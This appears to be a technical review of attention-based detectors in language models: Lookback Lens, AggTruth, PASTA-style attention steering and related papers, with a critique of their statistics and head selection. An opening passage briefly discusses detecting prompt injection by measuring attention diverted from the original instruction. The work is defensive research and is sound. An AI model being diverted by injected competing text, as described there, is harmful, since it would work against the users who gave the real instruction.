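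Hung and colleagues compared several forms of competing text and found that total attention to the original instruction was lower for the forms that diverted the model more often. But they compared only a handful of forms, using all heads, and the comparison provides little evidence about individual answers. The focus score fell only slightly as they made the data longer, so attention in the selected heads seems to be diluted much less than in heads that spread their attention evenly.

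Two later papers build on the method. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) applies the same kind of rule to newer models and keeps 19 heads in a Qwen model and 12 in a Gemma model. The Qwen model computes full attention in only ten layers, one in every four, which limits the choice of heads. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) replaces the threshold on the focus score with linear discriminant analysis, which can learn separate coefficients for several inputs. Both papers still aim to detect competing text in the prompt.

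### What happens when researchers raise the attention

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, changed the attention weights instead of reading them. The user marks part of the prompt, such as the instruction. In selected heads, their method, PASTA, multiplies the weight on every other token by 0.01 and then rescales all weights so that they sum to 1. If a head gave the instruction 0.10, it now gives it

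0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90) = 0.92

Zhang and colleagues steered each head alone on 1,000 training examples from each of four tasks to find suitable heads. They ranked the heads by the results and kept those near the top for every task. For LLaMA-7B, which has 1,024 heads, the selection left 25, 53 or 86, depending on the cut-off. Steering the selected heads raised the share of valid JSON answers from 60.0% to 96.6%. On a task where the model had to replace "he" and "she" with "they", accuracy rose from 71.8% to 96.4%.

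LLaMA-7B did worse at the JSON task with all heads steered than with no steering. Zhang and colleagues suggest that steering every head amplifies the instruction at the expense of everything else the model needs, and they recommend steering 50 to 150 heads. Steering selected heads can cause the same trade-off. In GPT-J, an older model, it raised the share of valid JSON from 28.8% to 91.5% but lowered the share that also contained the right occupation from 25.1% to 18.6%. This loss of content despite better formatting resembles the failures that Qi and colleagues found.

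In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) dispute the need to select heads. They add a constant B to the score of every instruction token, in every head, before the softmax, which multiplies the token's weight by e^B before rescaling. They report that on 15 tasks, mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, boosting all heads matched or beat PASTA. They argue that a small boost barely changes a head that gives the instruction little weight, so including that head does no harm.

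The two results may differ because the interventions differ in strength. PASTA's factor of 0.01 is equivalent to B = ln 100, or about 4.6. If a head's attention to the instruction starts at 0.10, B = 1 raises it to 0.23, while PASTA's factor raises it to 0.92. Applying PASTA's factor in all 1,024 heads nearly erases the rest of the prompt, so it's unsurprising that PASTA had to leave most heads unchanged. Guardieiro and colleagues likewise predict that too large a B suppresses details the model needs. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025) also steers all heads, but only when the instruction's share of attention is below a target, and an extreme target makes the output incoherent. A fair test of whether selecting heads helps would compare steering selected heads with steering all heads over a range of strengths.

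Steering can show that attention affects compliance, which a correlation can't. The two could be correlated just because difficult instructions both attract less attention and fail more often. When researchers keep the prompt fixed and change only the attention, any gain in compliance must come from that change. In another such experiment, *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* found that boosting attention to the instruction as the text grew longer improved compliance, though the model also began to echo the instruction. A constant boost of the same average size worked about as well.

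But the success of steering doesn't show that ordinary failures come from low attention. Extra attention may compensate for some other cause, such as the strong feed-forward push towards a forbidden word in Rana's experiment. The best heads to steer also aren't necessarily the best heads to read, so we can't assume that PASTA's selected heads would make a good detector. Suppose a head puts 0.01 of its attention on the instruction for every prompt. Raising this to 0.50 could help a great deal, but the original value can't distinguish good answers from bad ones because it never changes. A head with short value vectors could reliably signal failures and still have almost no effect when steered.

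### No direct test on broken instructions

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have both predicted broken instructions from per-head attention and compared selected heads with the average. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) uses attention to the prompt as a sign that a model is losing track of its instructions, but it averages the attention weights in the last layer. Attention Tracker comes closest, but its labels are for a different event.

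Research on how models process instructions gives mixed hints about how many heads such a detector would need. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) found three heads in one layer that track how much of a requested sentence length remains. Their combined output from the token that names the unit of length rises steadily and peaks just before the target length. A detector for length violations might need only these three heads, but it would have to read them at the right moment, because an average over the whole answer would mix their normally weak response at the start with the strong response near the end.

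Other instructions may depend on more heads. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) ranked heads by their causal effect when a model infers its task, once with instructions and once with worked examples. The top 20 heads for instructions had smaller effects than the top 20 for examples, which suggests that the model spreads its processing of instructions over more heads. The two lists shared only seven heads in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and four in the 8-billion ones. Three heads may be enough to detect violations of a sentence-length limit but miss most violations in a mix of requests about format, tone and vocabulary.

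## Lookback Lens: attention to the context against attention to the answer so far

Chuang and colleagues, from MIT and the University of Washington, suspected that contextual hallucinations occur when the model attends too little to the supplied text and too much to what it has already written. Lookback Lens measures this balance in every head. Unlike SAT Probe, it also compares a classifier that uses all 1,024 heads with classifiers that use only 10, 50 or 100, each head with its own coefficient.

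### Attention per token

Suppose the prompt has N tokens and the model has written t − 1 tokens of its answer. As the model produces token t, Lookback Lens computes for each head

context mean = (sum of the head's weights on the N context tokens) / N

answer mean = (sum of the head's weights on the t − 1 generated tokens) / (t − 1)

lookback ratio = context mean / (context mean + answer mean)

A ratio of 0.5 means the average context token gets as much attention as the average generated token. Below 0.5, the average generated token gets more.

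Because the ratio compares means per token, it can be tiny even when most of the attention goes to the context. Suppose 1,000 context tokens receive 0.70 in total and the generated tokens receive 0.30. With 10 generated tokens, the two means are 0.0007 and 0.03, and the ratio is about 0.02. With 50 generated tokens, the answer mean falls to 0.006 and the ratio rises to about 0.10, though neither share has changed. Written in terms of the shares,

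lookback ratio = 1 / (1 + (answer share / context share) × N / (t − 1))

so the feature depends on the length of the document and the position in the answer as well as on the head's attention.

Dividing by the number of tokens helps with a head that spreads its attention evenly. That head's share on the context falls as the answer grows, while its lookback ratio stays at 0.5. But for a head that always gives the context 0.70 of its attention, the division makes the ratio rise as the answer grows, even though the share is constant. Most heads probably fall between these two cases.

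The formula is also undefined at the first token of the answer, where t − 1 is zero. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) reimplements the feature and sets the answer mean to 0 at that token, which makes the ratio 1 in every head, whatever the model attends to.

*AggTruth* (2025), which retests Lookback Lens, points out that the "context" is the whole prompt, including the system prompt and the question. It therefore includes the prompt's first token, on which many heads put most of their attention. Suppose a head puts 0.80 of its attention on that token, 0.05 on the other 999 context tokens and 0.15 on 50 generated tokens. Its lookback ratio is 0.22, but would be 0.02 without the first token. The ratio is therefore a poor measure of such a head's attention to the document.

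*Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) splits this broad context up, computing separate values for the system prompt, the question, the marker that starts the response and the answer so far. It then keeps the heads whose values differ most between positive and negative training examples.

### From ratios to a score

Lookback Lens scores spans of text. It collects the ratios of all heads at token t in a vector v(t), averages these vectors over the T tokens of a span, and applies logistic regression:

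v̄ = [v(t) + v(t + 1) + … + v(t + T − 1)] / T

P(span is faithful) = σ(w · v̄ + b)

Averaging over the span keeps the heads separate, so v̄ still has one entry per head.

Chuang and colleagues tested two ways to choose the spans. *Marked spans* come from the labels, so each is entirely faithful or entirely hallucinated. Because these labels aren't available in practice, the team also slid an eight-token window along each answer. A window counts as hallucinated if it overlaps a hallucinated span by even one token.

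Llama-2-7B-Chat generated the data by summarising 1,000 news articles from the CNN/DM dataset and answering 2,655 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Each question came with a document containing the answer, placed between two irrelevant ones. GPT-4o checked each response against its source and listed the unsupported phrases. It labelled 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers as supported.

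Human evaluators then checked some of GPT-4o's verdicts, and a majority agreed with the verdict on 68 of 70 summaries and 47 of 50 answers. These summaries came from XSum, a different news dataset, and the evaluators saw GPT-4o's verdict before giving their own. They judged only whether the verdict on the whole response was right and did not check the marked phrases, which the classifier learns from.

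Chuang and colleagues did not use the existing dataset HaluEval because GPT-3.5 wrote its false examples to contrast with human-annotated true ones. A classifier might learn to tell the two sources apart instead of detecting errors. They also argue that attention is more meaningful when a model reads its own text, but this may matter less than they thought. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), Lookback Lens used the attention of Qwen3-14B, which read the text in place of the model that wrote it, and reached an AUROC of 0.838 on the open-source part of a benchmark. Adding the paper's own features raised this to 0.866.

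### Results within a task and across tasks

The main comparison is with classifiers trained on the model's hidden state, the vector of 4,096 numbers that represents a token at a given layer. Chuang and colleagues tried layers 24, 28 and 32. The table shows layer 28 because the window results for layer 24 are identical in both directions, which looks like a copying error. "Same task" is the average over two halves of the data, each tested with a classifier trained on the other. "Other task" means training on questions and testing on summaries, or the reverse.

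| Detector | Trained on | Marked spans, same task | Marked spans, other task | Windows, same task | Windows, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | Questions | 0.912 | 0.853 | 0.871 | 0.661 |
| Lookback Lens | Summaries | 0.888 | 0.820 | 0.853 | 0.660 |
| Hidden state | Questions | 0.914 | 0.836 | 0.973 | 0.577 |
| Hidden state | Summaries | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.952 | 0.588 |

On marked spans, the two kinds of detector are about equal. Lookback Lens transfers better than the hidden state from questions to summaries but worse from summaries to questions. On windows, the hidden state is clearly better within a task but clearly worse on transfer. Even joining four layers of hidden states into 16,384 features gives only 0.588 and 0.592 on transfer, well below the 0.66 that Lookback Lens gets from 1,024.

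The hidden state's scores within a task are suspiciously high, though. Windows should be harder to classify than marked spans, because a mostly faithful window can still count as hallucinated, yet the hidden state scores 0.973 on windows and 0.914 on marked spans.

Overlap between training and test data could explain this. Neighbouring windows share seven of their eight tokens. If the researchers split the data by window and not by answer, most test windows had near-copies in the training half, and a classifier with 4,096 features could memorise them. The paper doesn't say how they split it. A later experiment is consistent with this explanation. With the 13B model, they trained Lookback Lens on 2,499 separate questions from Natural Questions and tested it on the usual ones. It scored 0.933 on marked spans but 0.637 on windows. The training questions apparently came with one document instead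 of three, which may have lowered the scores, but the score on marked spans shows no sign of this.

So the hidden state's advantage within a task is probably weak evidence that it would do better on new answers, and Lookback Lens's own 0.871 is probably too high as well. A user who scores new text in windows can expect something closer to 0.65.

With marked spans, a classifier could separate some faithful spans from hallucinated ones by their position in the answer, without detecting anything about faithfulness. The faithful spans are whole faithful answers, the text before an answer's first error, or the text after its last error. The first two kinds always start at the answer's first token, while hallucinated phrases mostly start later, and the lookback ratio changes with position. The paper has no baseline that uses only position and length, so the size of this effect is unknown.

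The text-based detectors were weaker. Chuang and colleagues fine-tuned an entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another, on the same labels. On marked spans from the other task, it scored 0.551 for summaries and 0.710 for questions. A published entailment model trained on about 731,000 examples scored 0.766 for summaries and 0.586 for questions. But on windows from Natural Questions, the fine-tuned model scored 0.649, almost as good as Lookback Lens's 0.660.

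*Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) later tested Lookback Lens on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scoring it token by token on three tasks. With eight-token windows, it detected 12.6% of the hallucinated tokens on one task and almost none on the other two. The paper attributes this to the classifier overfitting to the faithful tokens, which are far more common. These results depend on the alarm threshold, so the AUROC could still be decent. But they show that a threshold suited to balanced data can make the detector useless where hallucinations are rare.

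### Ten heads, a hundred, or all of them

Chuang and colleagues ranked the heads by their coefficients in the full classifier, kept the top k, and trained a new classifier on those alone. They did this for marked spans on both transfers. With all heads, AUROC is 0.853 from questions to summaries and 0.820 from summaries to questions. Each table cell gives the two transfers in that order.

| Heads kept | k = 10 | k = 50 | k = 100 |
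|---|---|---|---|
| Largest coefficients of either sign | 0.712 / 0.792 | 0.823 / 0.803 | 0.828 / 0.811 |
| Most positive coefficients | 0.651 / 0.663 | 0.749 / 0.703 | 0.754 / 0.744 |
| Most negative coefficients | 0.595 / 0.664 | 0.675 / 0.702 | 0.744 / 0.730 |

A detector that uses a tenth of the heads performs nearly as well as the full detector, losing 0.025 on summaries and 0.009 on questions. With ten heads, or 1% of the total, the loss is 0.141 on summaries but 0.028 on questions. Chuang and colleagues conclude that the predictive power isn't concentrated in a few heads. That fits the transfer to summaries much better than the transfer to questions.

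A different choice of ten heads might also do better. A coefficient's size depends on the scale of its feature, and the paper mentions no rescaling of the ratios. A head whose ratio varies a lot can therefore have a large effect on the score with a coefficient too small to reach the top ten. The L2 penalty also spreads weight over heads that carry similar information. If twenty heads track the same signal, each may get a small coefficient and none may reach the top ten, even if one would have been enough to represent the group. The experiment therefore shows how well this way of selecting heads works, but not how few heads are needed.

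They also trained detectors on blocks of four layers, which have 128 heads each.

| Layers | Questions to summaries | Summaries to questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0.696 | 0.640 |
| 5–8 | 0.756 | 0.701 |
| 9–12 | 0.754 | 0.683 |
| 13–16 | 0.812 | 0.782 |
| 17–20 | 0.808 | 0.782 |
| 21–24 | 0.644 | 0.731 |
| 25–28 | 0.660 | 0.744 |
| 29–32 | 0.664 | 0.714 |

No block matches the full detector, but the middle layers come close. Layers 13–16 score only 0.016 and 0.029 below the 100 heads with the largest coefficients, even without selecting individual heads within the block. The best block was identified from these same transfer results, so its score is slightly inflated, but layers 17–20 do almost as well, so a lucky pick is unlikely. Much of the benefit of selecting heads here may come from finding the right depth.

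### Heads of both signs and the missing average

Using only positive or only negative heads clearly lowers performance. The 100 most positive heads get 0.754 and 0.744, against 0.828 and 0.811 for a mixed set of 100 heads of either sign. The positive set includes every positive head in the mixed set, so the mixed set must do better because of its negative heads.

Chuang and colleagues conjecture that positive heads keep the answer grounded in the context, while negative heads keep it consistent with itself, which requires attention to the generated text. They plot one example, in which the model added the unsupported phrase "and in Germany in the 14th century". During that phrase, the ratio fell in the most positive heads, especially the top one, and rose slightly in the most negative ones.

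This is what their conjecture predicts, but the evidence is a single answer, and negative coefficients can also arise because one head helps cancel another's noise. The length effect is an obvious source of this noise, since it can raise the ratio in many heads at once as the answer gets longer. A head could then have a negative coefficient just because it tracks position in the answer.

Both explanations are reasons not to use a plain average, which would either let heads of opposite sign offset each other or leave the shared length effect in place.

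But the paper reports no head-averaged baseline, so we can only guess how much worse the average would be. The closest result uses only the positive heads, and it still gives each head its own coefficient. Another useful test would have been the mean of the positive heads minus the mean of the negative ones. If that did as well as the full classifier, only the signs of the coefficients would matter.

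Anyone who runs this test can either compute each head's lookback ratio and average the ratios, or average the attention weights across heads first and compute a single ratio. Suppose there are 1,000 context tokens and 50 generated ones, and one head gives the context 0.95 of its attention while another gives it 0.05. Their ratios are 0.487 and 0.003, with a mean of 0.24. Averaging the weights first gives the context 0.50 of the attention, which makes the ratio 0.05. A detector could do well with one of these averages and badly with the other.

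### A detector trained on one model and used on another

The 13B version of the model has 1,600 heads, so a classifier with 1,024 coefficients doesn't fit it. Nor is there any reason for head 5 in layer 10 to do the same job in both models. Chuang and colleagues got around this by running both models on the same text, written by the 7B model, and fitting a linear regression that predicts the 7B model's lookback ratios from the 13B model's:

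x(7B) ≈ M · x(13B) + c

Here M is a table of 1,024 × 1,600 coefficients. Fitting it requires no new labels. The 7B classifier then scores the predicted ratios. Substituting the map into the classifier gives

w · (M · x(13B) + c) + b = (Mᵀw) · x(13B) + (w · c + b)

which is just another linear classifier on the 13B model's own heads. The map never identifies which head in one model corresponds to which head in the other. Each of the 1,600 heads gets a coefficient that mixes contributions from all 1,024 coefficients in the original detector.

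The table compares this transferred detector with one trained directly on the 13B model's attention. In the last row, the training data are the separate questions from Natural Questions.

| Trained on → tested on | Marked spans, 13B detector | Marked spans, 7B detector | Windows, 13B detector | Windows, 7B detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions → summaries | 0.840 | 0.735 | 0.604 | 0.588 |
| Summaries → questions | 0.843 | 0.782 | 0.608 | 0.605 |
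| Questions → questions | 0.933 | 0.806 | 0.637 | 0.624 |

Chuang and colleagues call the transferred results slightly worse. That is fair for windows, where scores were already low before the transfer, but on marked spans the drop is between 0.06 and 0.13. The task is also made easier because the two models belong to the same family and the 13B model reads text that the 7B model wrote. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the transferred detector catches the 13B model's own errors.

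Lookback Lens fails to transfer between models without a fitted map. Bar-Shalom and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with Mistral-7B, which also has 32 layers of 32 heads. On 104 words that both models had hallucinated, the lookback ratios of heads in the same position had a mean correlation of 0.07, and no correlation exceeded 0.19. They then trained Lookback Lens on five of six models and tested it on the sixth, holding out each model in turn. It averaged 0.515, barely above chance. Matching heads one to one by their mean ratios raised this to 0.571, still below the 0.598 they got from the model's token probabilities.

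This is a harder test than the 7B-to-13B test because it spans three model families and scores text token by token. The matching also used much less data than the regression, since it had only the mean ratios within a single test answer, while the regression had a set of texts that both models had processed.

### Choosing among sampled continuations

Chuang and colleagues also used the detector to steer what the model writes. At each step, the model samples eight continuations of eight tokens each. Lookback Lens scores each one for faithfulness from its averaged lookback ratios and keeps the one with the highest score. The model continues from there until the answer is complete.

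The classifier was trained only on the CNN/DM summaries. The table compares it with greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most probable next token, and with other classifiers used to choose among samples in the same way. The first column is the percentage of 1,000 XSum summaries that GPT-4o judged faithful. The second is the percentage of Natural Questions answers that contain the reference answer. The third is how faithful GPT-4o rated replies to the earlier conversation, on a scale from 1 to 10, for 50 questions from the MT-Bench benchmark.

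| Method | XSum | Natural Questions | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 49.0 | 71.2 | 6.08 |
| Lookback Lens | 58.6 | 74.2 | 6.27 |
| Hidden state, layer 28 | 48.9 | 73.0 | 5.71 |
| Entailment model, same labels | 44.1 | 72.5 | 5.72 |
| Entailment model, 731,000 examples | 59.0 | 74.2 | 6.12 |

On XSum, the number of unfaithful summaries fell from 510 to 414. A classifier using the hidden state also chose among eight samples and gained nothing, so sampling several continuations doesn't explain the improvement by itself. The benefit depends on the length of the continuations, since XSum reaches only 53.2% with four tokens and 57.7% with sixteen.

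All these results come from single runs, and Chuang and colleagues warn in the notes to their code that random sampling and GPT-4o's variability can change them. The XSum gain is over four times its standard error if the two sets of summaries are treated as independent samples, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The Natural Questions gain is about two and a half times its standard error. GPT-4o labelled the training data and also graded the XSum summaries, but the Natural Questions score doesn't depend on its judgement. The MT-Bench difference is too small to be informative with only 50 questions.

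A detector with an AUROC of about 0.66 on unfamiliar windows can help this much, likely in part because choosing among continuations is easier than the task AUROC measures. All eight continuations follow the same document and start at the same position in the answer, so N and t are equal and the length effect is the same for each. AUROC compares windows from different documents and positions, where differences in length can cause classification errors. Small advantages can also add up over the many choices in one summary.

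The 13B model benefited less. A detector trained on the 7B model's attention raised the 13B model's XSum score by 3.2 points, about as much as a detector trained on the 13B model's own attention. When the 7B detector was trained on summaries and applied to question answering, it did not significantly improve the 13B model's results.

Unlike the steering experiments of Zhang and colleagues, guided decoding doesn't change any head's attention and only uses it to score continuations. The gains are therefore evidence that lookback ratios can pick out the more faithful of several continuations. They don't show that forcing the model to look back at the document would make it more faithful. The method can also choose only among the continuations the model samples, so if all eight contain an error, the chosen one will too.

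## AggTruth: how many heads a detector needs

Lookback Lens counts the whole prompt as context, and in its original tests it did best with all 1,024 heads. *AggTruth*, by Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) at Wrocław Tech in Poland, presents a detector that reads only the attention to the supplied passage, leaving out the system prompt, the question and the prompt's first token. The paper also reports that this detector often works better with some of the heads removed.

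Matys and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini, which have 1,024 heads each, and a compressed version of Gemma-2-9B, which has 672. The models summarised news articles and answered questions about supplied passages, and GPT-4o marked the unsupported tokens. A human expert checked 75 samples and agreed with GPT-4o with a Cohen's kappa of 0.7 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Logistic regression then classified eight-token windows, labelled as in Lookback Lens.

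### Four features to choose from

Suppose a head gives the C tokens of the passage the weights a(1), …, a(C). AggTruth reduces them to one number in one of four ways. The simplest is the total:

sum = a(1) + a(2) + … + a(C)

The sum ignores where in the passage the attention goes. A head that puts 0.40 on one token has the same sum as a head that puts 0.004 on each of 100 tokens. Entropy tells them apart:

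entropy = −[a(1) log₂ a(1) + … + a(C) log₂ a(C) + b log₂ b]

Here b is the rest of the head's attention, which Matys and colleagues add as one extra entry so that the list sums to 1. Rescaling the passage weights would also make them sum to 1, but it would hide how much attention the passage gets. In the example, b is 0.60, and the entropy is 0.97 for the focused head and 3.63 for the other.

The remaining two features compare a head with the rest of its layer. One is the mean cosine similarity between the head's passage weights and those of each other head, which is 1 if all the heads distribute their attention in the same proportions. Matys and colleagues expected heads to become more alike when the model lacks a clear focus. The other is the Jensen-Shannon distance between the head and r, the layer's head-averaged attention:

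distance = √(½ × sum over i of [a(i) ln(a(i)/m(i)) + r(i) ln(r(i)/m(i))]), where m(i) = (a(i) + r(i)) / 2

This is zero if the head matches the average exactly. The average is only a reference point, and each head still gets its own feature and coefficient. None of the experiments uses the average itself as a detector.

Matys and colleagues recommend the sum because it is the fastest to compute and, they say, came closest to the best results overall. Their appendix shows the sum nearly tied with the Jensen-Shannon distance. It reports the percentage by which each detector's AUROC falls short of the best AUROC any detector reached on the same test set. Averaged over the four models and both training tasks, the shortfall is 4.1% for the Jensen-Shannon distance, 4.2% for the sum, 4.8% for entropy and 6.3% for cosine similarity.

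### Matching attention to tokens and correcting for length

A model computes its attention at step t before it picks token t, so that token can affect attention only from step t + 1, when it becomes part of the input. AggTruth therefore describes token t with the attention from step t + 1, while Lookback Lens uses step t.

This affects the guided decoding of Chuang and colleagues, who noted that attention can't help choose a single next token. When they compare eight continuations of eight tokens, the first step's attention is identical for all eight, so only the other seven steps help to choose between them. The shift probably matters much less for detection, because moving an eight-token window by one step leaves seven of its eight steps unchanged. The paper doesn't compare results with and without the shift.

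The sum also tends to fall as the answer grows, because the passage competes with more tokens. Matys and colleagues therefore add one feature that belongs to no head:

passage share = passage tokens / all tokens so far

A 500-token passage in a 600-token prompt has a 0.83 share of the context at the start of the answer and a 0.625 share after 200 answer tokens. If a head attends evenly to every token, its summed attention to the passage equals this share, so a linear classifier can remove the length effect completely by subtracting the share from the sum. For other heads, the correction is only approximate.

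But the passage share also reflects how far the answer has progressed. If errors cluster late in the answers, the classifier can predict some of them from position alone. The paper gives no results for the passage share by itself or for the detector without it.

### The retest of Lookback Lens

Matys and colleagues tested Lookback Lens on Llama-2-7B-Chat, first with the classifiers that Chuang and colleagues had released, and then after retraining the method on their own prompts with its published script. They trained on either Natural Questions or the CNN/DM summaries and tested on the other three datasets, including HotPotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

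| Detector | Trained on | Natural Questions | HotPotQA | XSum | CNN/DM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens, released | Questions | – | 0.554 | 0.666 | 0.635 |
| Lookback Lens, retrained | Questions | – | 0.752 | 0.643 | 0.681 |
| Hidden state, layer 24 | Questions | – | 0.717 | 0.625 | 0.629 |
| AggTruth Sum | Questions | – | 0.723 | 0.670 | 0.710 |
| Lookback Lens, released | Summaries | 0.506 | 0.506 | 0.722 | – |
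| Lookback Lens, retrained | Summaries | 0.521 | 0.523 | 0.700 | – |
| Hidden state, layer 24 | Summaries | 0.628 | 0.707 | 0.700 | – |
| AggTruth Sum | Summaries | 0.660 | 0.724 | 0.706 | – |

The retrained Lookback Lens and AggTruth Sum perform similarly when trained on questions, though Lookback Lens does better on HotPotQA. When trained on summaries, they perform about equally on other summaries, but Lookback Lens drops close to chance on questions, while AggTruth Sum scores 0.660 and 0.724.

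With all heads, AggTruth Sum trained on summaries still gets 0.660 and 0.722 on the two sets of questions, so head selection can't explain this collapse. It does explain AggTruth's small lead when trained on questions and tested on summaries. With all heads, that version gets only 0.582 on XSum, well below Lookback Lens's 0.643.

The summaries contain something that carries over to questions, because the hidden-state classifier transfers too. The released classifiers fail in the same way as the ones Matys and colleagues retrained, so mistakes in the retraining can't be the whole explanation. Chuang and colleagues had reported 0.660 for the same transfer, from CNN/DM to Natural Questions, so the new data are probably part of the cause.

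GPT-4o judged 74.4% of Llama-2's CNN/DM summaries to be supported here, against 49.6% in the original study. For Natural Questions, the figure was 54.9% here and 67.8% in the original. Both studies used the same model and judge, so differences this large must come from the prompts, the choice of examples or the way GPT-4o was asked to judge.

Matys and colleagues suspect that the broad definition of context is the cause, because the instructions and the question change with the task. This is plausible, but shifting all test windows' scores by the same amount does not change AUROC. The ranking gets worse only if the shift varies within the test set.

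Length varies within the test set and affects the lookback ratio, so a classifier trained on summaries may learn where errors tend to occur in a summary. This would help on XSum but not on short answers. It would also fit the one-sided failure, since a classifier trained on short answers has less chance to learn such a pattern. AggTruth has a separate feature for length, which may prevent this problem.

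The paper could have tested the first explanation by computing the lookback ratio on the passage alone, and the second by adding the passage share to Lookback Lens, but it does neither. It also retests Lookback Lens only on Llama-2, because the released code is hard to adapt to other models. The collapse is a good reason to distrust a lookback detector on a new task, but it doesn't show that the ratio itself is the problem.

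### Ways to select heads

Matys and colleagues compared several selectors, all of which use the labels of the training set:

- **Ratio of medians.** For each head, divide the feature's median in hallucinated windows by its median in faithful ones. Keep the heads with the highest and lowest ratios, half from each end.
- **Better than random.** Add a feature made of random numbers, fit the classifier, and keep the heads whose coefficients are larger in size than that of the random feature. Repeat this several times and keep the heads that pass often enough. A stricter version accepts only positive coefficients.
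- **Lasso.** Fit a classifier with an L1 penalty and keep the heads with non-zero coefficients.
- **Spearman correlation.** Rank heads by how strongly their feature correlates with the label and keep a chosen fraction, provided that p is below 0.001.

The p-value threshold is less strict than it appears because neighbouring windows overlap so much. There are far fewer independent examples than windows, so weak correlations look significant. On the Llama-2 summaries, 96% of heads passed the threshold.

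The Spearman selector also tests heads one at a time, so it can drop a head that is useful only for cancelling another head's noise. Lasso and the random-feature test can keep such a head because they fit all heads at once.

### How AUROC changes with the number of heads

For each model, Matys and colleagues report results for one feature using all heads, the heads chosen by the best selector, and a much smaller selection. The table shows the AUROC for each, averaged over the three test sets, with the share of heads kept in brackets.

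| Model and feature | Trained on | All heads | Best selection | Smallest selection listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, sum | Questions | 0.669 | 0.701 (48%) | 0.697 (20%) |
| Llama-2, sum | Summaries | 0.696 | 0.697 (96%) | 0.677 (46%) |
| Llama-3.1, distance | Questions | 0.750 | 0.752 (97%) | 0.750 (19%) |
| Llama-3.1, distance | Summaries | 0.778 | 0.778 (87%) | 0.773 (43%) |
| Phi-3.5, distance | Questions | 0.666 | 0.678 (77%) | 0.661 (20%) |
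| Phi-3.5, distance | Summaries | 0.680 | 0.680 (95%) | 0.681 (31%) |
| Gemma-2, sum | Questions | 0.652 | 0.659 (50%) | 0.659 (20%) |
| Gemma-2, sum | Summaries | 0.644 | 0.667 (50%) | 0.664 (10%) |

AggTruth concludes that the best results need at least about half the heads, that 10–20% are enough for some tasks, and that careful selection is essential. The table supports the second claim best. The smallest selections do about as well on average as all heads, and the largest loss is 0.019.

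In four of the eight rows, the best selection keeps nearly all the heads (87–97%) and gains at most 0.002, so "essential" is too strong a word for head selection. Most of the remaining gain comes from a few test sets, such as XSum, where Llama-2's score rises from 0.582 to 0.670.

Even these gains are probably overstated, because Matys and colleagues picked the best selector by its results on the test sets. Their tables include at least 13 versions of the selectors, so one would likely have beaten the full set of heads by luck. Someone choosing a selector before seeing the test results would gain less, and might do worse than with the full set.

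The effect of selecting heads also varies by dataset, which the averages don't show. When the Gemma-2 detector trained on summaries keeps 10% of the heads, or about 67, its score drops from 0.662 to 0.617 on XSum but rises from 0.697 to 0.749 on HotPotQA and from 0.572 to 0.625 on Natural Questions. Selection may have removed heads that had learned the style of one summary dataset. But when the Gemma-2 detector trained on questions keeps 20% of the heads, it improves on HotPotQA and CNN/DM and gets worse on XSum, so smaller selections don't reliably transfer better.

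Chuang and colleagues found that Lookback Lens does best with all heads, which seems to contradict this, but both sets of results fit a performance curve that rises steeply up to about a tenth of the heads and is nearly flat after that. The smaller subsets they tested held 1%, 5% and 10% of the heads, while AggTruth's tables start at 10%. They also used a different feature, and marked spans instead of windows. They apparently ranked heads without rescaling the features, whereas AggTruth rescales each one to between 0 and 1.

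The two detectors differ more clearly in how well they work with only positive heads. Lookback Lens did much worse when restricted to positive coefficients. For AggTruth, the positive-only selector produced the smallest selections for Llama-2 and Llama-3.1 trained on summaries, and these lost only 0.019 and 0.005 on average. Matys and colleagues also compared each head's mean summed attention to the passage in faithful and hallucinated text. In most datasets and models, this attention was generally higher in faithful text, and in some datasets that was true of almost all heads.

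If most heads move in the same direction, few cancel each other out, so averaging them loses less information. The plain average of AggTruth's sums might therefore be a strong baseline that would need no head selection and almost no training, but the paper doesn't include it.

### Ranking heads by how far the classes differ

*Logical Consistency as a Bridge* selects heads by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. For each head, it compares the distribution of lookback ratios in correct answers, p, with the distribution in wrong answers, q:

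KL(p, q) = sum over values x of p(x) ln(p(x) / q(x))

KL divergence detects a head whose ratios have the same median in both classes but vary more in wrong answers, which a comparison of medians would miss. The method then ranks the heads by divergence and keeps the top ones until they account for 85% of the total. For example, if five heads had divergences of 5, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, it would keep the first three.

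In Llama-3.1-70B, a small group of heads has high divergences and many others have low ones. AggTruth concludes that the small group holds the core of the information and that most other heads provide only weak signals. The weak heads may still be useful, since many of them combined can make a strong detector. The paper says that selecting heads preserves performance, but it doesn't report performance with all heads or how many remain after selection.

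The detector in these results also looks for a different failure, factual errors, because the questions come without documents. It uses a small neural network instead of logistic regression. On the four models tested, its average accuracy is 0.3 to 4.2 percentage points below that of a hidden-state detector.

### Variation that a sum discards

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Contextual Hallucinations in Large Language Models with Frequency-Aware Attention*, look at how unevenly a head's attention runs along the text. They treat the weights on successive tokens as a signal, like a sound wave, and use a Fourier transform to split it into slow and fast waves. They remove the slow waves, turn the rest back into a list of numbers z, one per token, and compute

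feature(head) = √(z(1)² + z(2)² + … + z(n)²)

The cut-off keeps only waves that repeat about every two tokens. For example, the weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, 0, 0.2, 0 both sum to 0.4, but the feature is 0 for the first set and 0.2 for the second. Each head has one such feature for the context and another for the answer so far, which makes 2,048 features for Llama-2 7B.

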